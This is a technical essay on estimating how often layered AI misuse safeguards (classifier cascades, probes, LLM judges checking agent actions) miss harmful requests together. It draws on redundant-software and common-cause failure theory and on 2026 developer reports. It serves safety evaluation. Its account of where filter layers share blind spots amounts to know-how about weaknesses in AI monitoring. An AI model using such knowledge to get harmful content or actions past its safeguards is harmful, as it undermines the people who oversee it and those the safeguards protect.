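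Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two later designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and the scoring criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Testers no longer had to spend credits on their attempts. The extra help and money should have led to more filter failures, but testers may have made many careless attempts once attempts were free, which would lower the failure rate even if the filters had not improved.

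The rates are also not miss rates, because this definition doesn't count getting a detailed answer to one dangerous question, or to five, as a serious failure. A stack with a rate of 5 per million attempts could still miss a far larger share of individual harmful requests.

The compute savings are much better established, since they do not depend on a handful of events. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 design. That design had a 23.7% overhead, so the production system's would be 0.8%, in line with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports.

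The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic with the original system to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the production system. The measurements come from different periods, so part of the difference may be due to changes in what users asked.

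### A topic filter at OpenAI and probes at Google

OpenAI's layered filter for biology is also an escalation cascade. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor, a slower language model that works through the content before reaching a verdict, examines it for harm. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, looks for harmful exchanges from the first stage.

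Topic is easier to judge than harm, so a topic filter may have a very high catch rate. But it also escalates every biology student along with the few people who intend harm, and the monitor has to separate them. The catch rates multiply here too. If the topic filter escalates 99% of harmful biology requests and the monitor blocks 90% of those, the cascade catches 89%, and a better topic filter could raise that to 90% at most.

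Scores for a single layer are not enough for this calculation. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content, OpenAI gives its internal Safety Reasoner an F1 score of 82.8% on one public set of examples and 81.3% on another. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. A classifier could score 82.8% if it misses 5% of harmful items and about 73% of its flags are correct, or if it misses 28% and about 97% are correct. Estimating a stack requires the catch rate and precision separately, as well as the classifier's performance on the cases that the topic filter escalates.

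Google also combines probes, which need little compute, with slower models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests on requests for help with cyberattacks. Pairing a probe with a prompted classifier, a general language model that follows written instructions for spotting harm, gave the best accuracy for a small amount of compute. The savings come from the probe, so the language model presumably processes only part of the traffic, as in an escalation cascade. Google has used the findings in deploying probes on Gemini, its main family of models.

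The researchers had to design new kinds of probe because the usual ones performed poorly on long inputs. The new designs handled length, but the probes also needed more varied training data to perform well across different kinds of conversation. Missed detections matter more for a probe that escalates than for one layer in a veto stack. If the probe misses something in a very long conversation, the classifier behind it can't correct the mistake because the conversation is never passed on.

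### What the developers claim for their 2026 stacks

The launch documents for the newest models list many layers, and the layers do not all work in the same way.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. It classed the model's cybersecurity capability as critical, a level at which it requires protection against malicious users both during development and before release. But the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. OpenAI says the tests measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack" and that the classifiers make misuse much harder. The results can therefore supply only one factor of the joint miss rate. Finding the other means testing the classifiers on the attempts that get past the model.

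In Astra's stack, one layer can change another's threshold without blocking or escalating a request itself. When OpenAI flags a user as potentially high-risk, it can make the model refuse a wider range of that person's requests. A single miss rate for the model is then an average over at least two settings, and the setting a determined attacker faces depends on whether OpenAI has already flagged the account.

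Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes several layers: training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted access programme. Google evaluates the coverage of its misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to attack. For biology, AI News reports that Google DeepMind trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers and probes to flag risky activity as it happens, and analyses its logs. Log analysis can lead to closing an account, but it cannot recall an answer the user already has. It therefore belongs in an estimate of how long someone could keep misusing the system, not in the miss rate for a single request.

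The same goes for the offline monitoring in Anthropic's stack for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The other three layers Anthropic lists against cyber misuse are access controls, safety training and classifiers. It set the classifiers to block many harmless or borderline requests so that fewer dangerous ones would pass, and calls these extra refusals the "safety margin".

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a flag does not necessarily end in a refusal. A legitimate user who is wrongly flagged therefore loses some quality but perhaps not the whole answer. For a harmful request, protection depends partly on what Opus 4.8 would reveal, so flagging the request does not automatically prevent harm.

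Anthropic also reported that these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the January system flagged, because the two come from different models and cover different subjects. A per-session rate can also be much higher than a per-exchange rate, since a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 50 exchanges and each exchange had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, 4.9% of sessions would include at least one.

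Later models keep much of this arrangement. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of the five levels in its draft scale, but testers may have found less severe ones.

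The stack also varies with the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic relaxes those safeguards in Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply to use. For those organisations, the vetting has to prevent some of the misuse that the classifiers prevent for everyone else, and a test of Fable cannot measure how well the vetting works.

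None of these statements about the 2026 models gives a joint miss rate. The closest figure from any of the three companies is still the 4.4% Anthropic measured for its 2025 system. It applies to one set of attempts and a design the company has since replaced.

Even a good joint figure can go out of date quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A miss rate measured in June would have needed measuring again in August.

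## Second step: calculate the joint miss rate, with and without correlation

The miss rates worked out so far for veto stacks and cascades mostly assumed that the layers miss independently. For two layers, dropping that assumption takes one more number, the miss correlation φ. If the layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same harmful cases, the share that both miss is exactly

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

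Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity for layered safeguards. It follows from the definition of correlation, so it needs no model of how the filters work. Each harmful case scores 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer catches it. The covariance of two layers' scores is their joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of the scores for a layer with miss rate p is √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying the correlation by that product gives the covariance, which is the identity's second term.

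### Two layers that each miss 5%

For the two 5% filters of the opening example, p₁p₂ is 0.25% and the square root is 4.75%.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

In the worse version of that example, where the second filter missed 200 of the 500 requests that reached it, φ is 0.37. Such values are realistic, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports measured correlations from about zero to 0.75. At φ = 0.3, the second filter still stops two thirds of what gets past the first. This is far less than the 95% its own miss rate suggests, but still a good reason to keep it.

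The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are poor. If both layers have miss rate p, the joint miss rate is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p times the independent value, p². At φ = 0.3 this factor is 6.7 for layers that miss 5%, 31 for layers that miss 1%, and 301 for layers that miss 0.1%. If a developer improves both filters from a 5% miss rate to 1%, the joint miss rate falls 25-fold when misses are independent, but only about 5.5-fold, from 1.7% to 0.31%, when φ stays at 0.3. For two filters that each miss 1%, even a φ of 0.01 nearly doubles the joint miss rate.

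### Bounds that need no correlation

An evaluator who knows only the separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂, can still put bounds on the joint miss rate. It is at most the smaller of the two, because the layers cannot both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. It is at least zero, or p₁ + p₂ − 1 if that is larger. Two filters that each miss 5% of cases can therefore have any joint miss rate from 0% to 5%, while two that each miss 60% must both miss at least 20%. Without evidence about how the misses overlap, an evaluator cannot guarantee that two filters together miss fewer cases than the better one alone.

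Unequal miss rates also limit φ itself. With p₁ as the smaller rate, its largest possible value is

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

For filters that miss 1% and 20%, the maximum φ is 0.20. At that value, the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses. For two filters that each miss 5%, the same φ gives a joint miss rate of 1.2%, so the second filter catches 76% of what the first misses. φ is therefore hard to interpret without both miss rates.

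The identity also assumes that both layers judge the same text. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, one layer in a deployed stack may alter the request or add an instruction to it. The next layer then judges different text, so miss rates measured on the original requests do not apply to such a stack.

### Correlation without a shared flaw

Two filters can miss the same cases even if their makers never met and the filters share no defect. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why this happens with computer programs. Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions side by side and take a majority vote. Reliability calculations for this method, called N-version programming, usually assumed that the versions fail independently.

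Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the problem with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the tosses are independent under either condition. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. But both coins land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than ½ × ½ = 0.25. Seeing one tail makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes a second tail more likely.

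With filters, the harmful case takes the place of the condition. Let a case's difficulty θ be the share of all the filters developers might build that would miss it, and pick two of those filters at random. On a case of difficulty θ they both miss with probability θ². Averaged over all harmful cases, this gives

joint miss rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Multiplying the miss rates gives the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every case is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So filters picked independently will, on average, miss together more often than this product. Low miss rates don't prevent this, because the excess depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across cases.

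*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example of a program with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On each of the four rare inputs, a randomly chosen program has a probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, such a program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often, because nearly all the failures fall on the same few inputs.

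Hardware can behave in the same way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model by Hughes in which the operating environment varies instead of the input. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In an extreme case, one environment in ten disables every pump and the others disable none. Each pump then fails 10% of the time, and so does the pair. If instead every pump had a 10% chance of failing in every environment, the pair would fail 1% of the time.

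Glass plates also show this effect if the task is to block both polarizations of ordinary lamplight. One plate at Brewster's angle transmits all the p-polarized light and 74.2% of the s-polarized light, or 87.1% of the total. Multiplying the total rates for two plates gives 75.89%, but the two plates transmit 77.55%, even when the light reflected between them escapes. The 1.66 percentage point difference equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with polarization in place of difficulty.

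Eckhardt and Lee's result is about the average over all the pairs that might have been picked. A particular pair can do better, and may by luck even fail on entirely different inputs. They compare this to getting two heads from a fair coin, which doesn't prove the coin is biased. Filters trained on the same examples can also do worse than the formula predicts, because they are not picked independently.

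### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence came a year later. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that the screening would not weed out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

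Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

In one pair, a Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of those and 613 more. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3. The pair's φ is 0.59, the maximum possible for two programs with those failure rates.

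About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some arose because programmers independently had the same misunderstanding. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the affected programs but made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared mistake need not produce many shared failures. Knight and Leveson based their test on failures rather than the program text because in operation it matters only whether programs fail together, not why.

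Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result because the programs were short, most of the writers had little professional experience, and everyone solved the same problem. They also said that redundant versions might still be worth having, though with less benefit than the independence calculation predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the experiment's data, systems of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some of these systems were worse than some single programs.

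AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking a majority vote within every possible trio cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.3.

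Failures were also unevenly spread across the trios. More than two thirds of the 17,296 trios never failed, while the remaining 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical single program. An engineer who builds one trio could therefore see a failure count far from the overall average.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had blamed the difficulty of the task rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. The disagreement matters for content filters because several filters may learn from the same written policy. If that policy is unclear about some kind of request, the filters may still miss the same requests even if they use different models or come from different vendors.

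### What happens as the stack gets deeper

A pair's correlation does not say how much a third or fifth layer will help. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, with a difficulty of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 41%. The average miss rate is again 5%. Two filters with these miss rates, independent on any given case, both miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%,

which corresponds to a φ of 0.30.

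Each filter catches easy cases more often than hard ones, so hard cases make up 10% of the first filter's input, 82% of the second's and 99.5% of the third's. The second filter therefore misses 34% of its input, and every later one misses about 41%. If the filters' misses were independent, each filter would miss 5% of its input and cut the remaining harm by a factor of 20. With correlated misses, each filter from the third on cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4. Bringing the joint miss rate below 0.01% therefore takes eight filters, compared with four if their misses were independent.

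Suppose instead that every filter misses the same 1.57% of harmful cases, and that each filter misses 3.48% of the others at random. One filter still misses 5%, two together still miss 1.69%, and φ is still 0.30.

| Layers in a veto stack | Independent misses | 10% of cases hard | 1.57% of cases invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.69% | 1.69% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.69% | 1.57% |
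| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 1.57% |

Testing the filters singly or in pairs cannot distinguish the last two columns. If three filters each miss 5% and each pair jointly misses 1.69%, the joint miss rate of all three could be anywhere from 0% to 1.69%. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe a redundant system. To find the joint miss rate of three layers, an evaluator has to count the cases that all three miss.

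Adding more such layers can't bring the joint miss rate below the share of invisible cases. P-polarized light sets a similar limit on how little light a pile of plates at Brewster's angle can transmit. It makes up half of ordinary lamplight, so if the reflected light is lost, the pile transmits 61% of the total after five plates, 52.5% after ten and 50.1% after twenty, and never less than 50%.

Adding members can't lower the miss rate as far in a majority vote as in a veto stack. As a veto stack gets deeper, the only harm that still gets through is harm with a difficulty of 100%, but a large group of voting programs will fail on any input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding programs can make a voting system worse. Where it did help, their model often required many more programs than it would have if failures were independent. In one example,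 getting the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen programs instead of five.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers long ago stopped simply multiplying failure probabilities for redundant equipment. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". Most of the nuclear plant studies completed shortly before then had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

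A simple way to include them is the beta factor, β. It is the probability that, when one component has failed, a common cause has disabled the others as well. Two layers with miss rate p then have a joint miss rate of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the rate of shared misses, and the second is the rate at which the remaining misses coincide by chance. For two filters that each miss 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.70% at β = 0.1 and 1.6% at β = 0.3. The 1.6% is close to the 1.7% at φ = 0.3 because β and φ are nearly equal when the layers have equal, small miss rates.

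Littlewood cites values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for real equipment. In one of his examples, a system needs at least two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each has to stay below about 0.5%. For a first rough calculation, the IAEA guide suggests a β of 0.1, which it calls presumably conservative. That value comes from experience with valves, pumps and generators, so using it for content filters is not justified without measurements.

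In this simple form, the beta factor assumes that a common cause disables every layer at once. The joint miss rate therefore can't fall below βp, much as in the column of invisible cases. With β = 0.3 and a 5% miss rate for each filter, the minimum is 1.5%, however many filters are stacked.

Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful cases with β = 0.1, so that 0.5% of harmful cases are shared misses. The developer then retrains both filters until each misses only 1%, but the retraining removes none of the shared misses. β therefore rises to 0.5, and the joint miss rate falls from 0.70% to about 0.50%. Keeping β at 0.1 would have given an estimate of 0.11%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether improvements remove shared faults as readily as separate ones, so an estimate for a retrained filter should not reuse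 the old β.

### Layers that differ on purpose

So far every filter has come from one population, with the same cases difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For a filter built by method A and another built by method B, the joint miss rate becomes

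(mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the joint miss rate is then lower than it would be if the two methods missed cases independently.

Suppose half of the harmful requests arrive in short conversations and half in long ones. Filter A misses 1% of the short and 9% of the long, and filter B misses 9% of the short and 1% of the long. Each misses 5% overall. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, together they miss 1% × 9% = 0.09% of each group, about a third of the 0.25% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Two filters with A's miss rates would together miss 0.41%.

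Two glass plates can do the same to lamplight. Rotating the second plate a quarter turn around the beam makes light that was p-polarized for the first plate s-polarized for the second. The pair then transmits 74.2% of the light, compared with 75.9% from multiplying the plates' individual transmission rates and 77.5% when the plates are aligned. Ten plates in each orientation transmit about 5%, whereas twenty aligned plates always transmit at least half. The four selenium films of different thicknesses described earlier work on the same principle, with wavelength in place of polarization.

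Nobody can calculate software's blind spots the way a designer can calculate a film's, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's data, it was positive. They got a negative value from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but the later review calls that case rather contrived.

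Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. A mixed pair never has a higher expected joint miss rate than the average of the two matched pairs, AA and BB, but it can have a higher one than the better matched pair. If method B produces much weaker filters than method A, two A filters may beat one of each, however differently B fails. Conversely, two mediocre methods with different blind spots may beat a pair built with the best methods. Choosing a layer only for its own miss rate, or only for being different, can therefore produce a worse pair.

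### Which way correlation cuts

The calculations above apply to a veto stack. In an escalation cascade, a miss by either layer lets harm through, so the miss rate is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate, and more overlap between the layers' misses lowers it. For two layers that each miss 5% of harmful content, the cascade's miss rate falls from 9.75% with independent misses to 8.3% at φ = 0.3.

The same formulas give the false refusal rate with the veto stack and the cascade swapped, so overlap between the layers' false flags on legitimate requests lowers false refusals in a veto stack and raises them in a cascade. An evaluator has to measure this overlap separately from the overlap in misses, because two filters may miss different attacks and still wrongly flag the same nursing question.

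The table shows the effect of raising each correlation from 0 to 0.3 for two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones.

| | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Veto stack | rises from 0.25% to 1.7% | falls from 1.99% to 1.69% |
| Escalation cascade | falls from 9.75% to 8.3% | rises from 0.01% to 0.31% |

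## Third step: measure joint misses on a fixed set of cases

An evaluator who can run the layers on a labelled set of harmful cases can count the joint misses directly, without estimating φ.

The evaluator fixes every layer's threshold, then runs each layer separately on every harmful case, including cases that another layer has already caught, and records the results in a table with one row per case and one column per layer. The share of rows with a miss in every column is the joint miss rate, and the share of misses in each column is that layer's single miss rate. The evaluator reports the joint rate beside the product of the single rates to show how wrong multiplication would have been. The logs of a working veto stack cannot replace this table, because later layers usually never receive a request that an earlier layer has blocked.

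### Why evaluators multiply instead

Developers publish each filter's miss rate, but demonstrating a very small joint miss rate takes a lot of testing, so it is tempting to multiply the published rates instead. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli describe the same temptation in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose three versions of a control program each fail once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the system fails when two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1%.

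Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have to measure joint failures directly, and that for aircraft this would take too long. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate about a thousandfold. An evaluator can measure joint misses in content filters because their rate is more likely to be near one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

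*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* multiplies the layers' miss rates in its program code, under a comment that reads "independence assumption", but then gives reasons to doubt the result. For example, filters on requests and answers may both fail to parse Telugu written in another script, so miss rates measured in English do not give the joint miss rate for a service in India.

*CivicShield* adjusts the product of the miss rates with an assumed correlation ρ, which moves the estimate towards the miss rate of the worst layer. For two layers that each miss 5%, a ρ of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 0.61%, while a φ of 0.3 gives 1.7%, so the two correlations are not interchangeable. The right ρ can only be found by measuring the joint misses.

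### How many cases it takes

If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in N independent cases is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if there are no joint misses in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 1%.

Showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number at 2,995 and finds that the largest of eight well-known test suites has only 2,100 cases. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. To pass reliably, the stack needs a true joint miss rate well below 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.05%, it would get through 3,000 cases without a joint miss only about 22% of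 the time.

Multiplying the filters' separate miss rates seems to require far fewer test cases than measuring joint misses, but only if the filters' errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose two filters each run on 100 harmful cases and neither misses any. Each then has a miss rate below 3%, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.09%. But if both filters ran on the same 100 cases, the absence of joint misses shows only that the joint rate is below 3%. The 33-fold difference between 3% and 0.09% comes entirely from assuming independence.

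The 3/N rule assumes the cases are independent, but test sets often contain many variants of a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 variants per template and r = 0.1, 3,000 cases count as about 880 independent ones. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence. Adding cases also doesn't help if they don't resemble the harmful requests the stack will receive.

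A percentage is not enough without a count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the number of cases and the rounding. Fourteen misses in 3,000 cases, for example, would round to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

Wrong labels especially distort a count of joint misses. If 15 of 3,000 supposedly harmful cases are in fact harmless, accurate filters will all let those 15 through. The table then shows a joint miss rate of 0.5%, even if the filters catch everything harmful, and the misses look strongly correlated. Someone therefore has to read the joint misses, which is practical because there are usually few of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for checking requests, describes such a review, in which the developers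 sorted 1,420 apparent errors into real errors, wrong labels and cases too ambiguous to settle.

### A count for filters on agents' actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire in October 2026, gives the most detailed count of joint misses without an adaptive attacker. The layers it evaluates judge the actions of AI agents, not chat content. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, delete files or send data over a network. Yang's earlier paper, *AgentTrust* (2026), describes a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The program answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and "review" passes the decision to a person or a second policy.

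The stack in the October study has one layer of 174 written rules that each look for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four layers are judges, general language models that read the action and choose among the same four answers. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They did not receive the description that came with each action, because 126 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat.

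Yang ran all five layers on 1,119 labelled actions. The labels say that 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 allowed with a warning, and the misses are counted on the 560. The actions come from three sets:

- 300 that the developers had used to tune the rules, with 129 to block.
- 630 written later, with 344 to block. When one of these exposed a gap, the developers added a rule, so the rules had an advantage here too.
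- 189 mostly about cloud services and other areas that the rules did not cover, with 87 to block.

The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), and Opus missed 59 (10.5%). Multiplying these rates predicts about 8 joint misses (1.4%), and there were 7 (1.3%). Haiku also missed 59, so multiplying predicts about 6 joint misses for Haiku and Opus (1.1%), but there were 29 (5.2%). Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught only 30. From these counts, φ is −0.02 for the rules and Opus and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

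### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks of different sizes and accuracies, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so their geometric mean is also 10.5%, and ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.32. Together, the two judges stop as much as 1.32 independent layers with that miss rate. The same calculation gives the earlier result for glass, that ten plates with trapped reflections filter as well as about five independent ones.

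If all the misses are independent, the answer equals the number of layers. The minimum, or floor, occurs when the most accurate layer misses only cases that every other layer also misses. The joint miss rate is then the smallest single miss rate, so the floor is

ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates).

A value is hard to interpret without its floor, which is 1 if the layers are equally accurate and higher if they are not. For one filter that misses 1% and another that misses 20%, the floor is 1.48, so a result of 1.48 would mean that the weaker filter adds nothing.

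The table uses Yang's strict definition, which counts "review" as a miss because the layer has not stopped the action. The figures above use the lenient definition, which counts "review" as a catch. The predicted counts come from multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

| Layers | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
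| Opus + Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Haiku + Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 0.2 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules + Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
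| Rules + Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Rules + Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules plus one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09. Multiplying miss rates becomes less accurate as more judges are added. Four judges all missed the same 19 actions, more than a hundred times the number predicted by multiplying, and together they were worth fewer layers than the rules plus any one of them.

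Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Yang later added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and tested it on the two newer sets of actions. It gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers when paired with each of the other judges, about the same as a pair of Claude models, and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

The pattern also held when Yang collected the Claude judges' answers again with fixed model versions, although the individual judges' miss rates changed a lot. By the lenient count, Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In the new collection, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. The judge pairs were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the rule pairs 1.88 to 2.18.

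An evaluator also has to check which model gave each answer. Yang asked for Opus 5, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call showed the substitution. It affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar set, compared with 32% in the set used for tuning.

### What the agent study leaves uncertain

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they are independent. Seven joint misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true joint rate from 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the product of the separate miss rates. Before collecting the new answers, Yang had decided to call a pair independent only if the odds of the judge missing an action when the rules missed it were between half and twice the odds when the rules caught it. None of the four rule pairs met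 this standard after correction for testing several pairs. For the rules and GPT-5.5, which had only two joint misses under the lenient definition, the 90% interval for the ratio of these odds ran from 0.31 to 10.

A layer can also be inaccurate even when its errors correlate weakly with its partner's. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two sets but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the unfamiliar one. Even if such a layer is independent of its partner, it lets through about half of what the partner misses. Yang first concluded that stacks of rules and a judge were better than stacks of two judges, then withdrew this as a general claim. The stacks with rules won all 12 comparisons on the second set by the strict count but came out ahead in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar set.

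All three sets came from the project that built the rules. On 558 dangerous commands from another research team, every layer missed most of them. Yang rescaled each pair's result so that 0 meant the floor and 1 meant independence. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but multiplying miss rates no longer gave a good estimate of joint misses for any pair.

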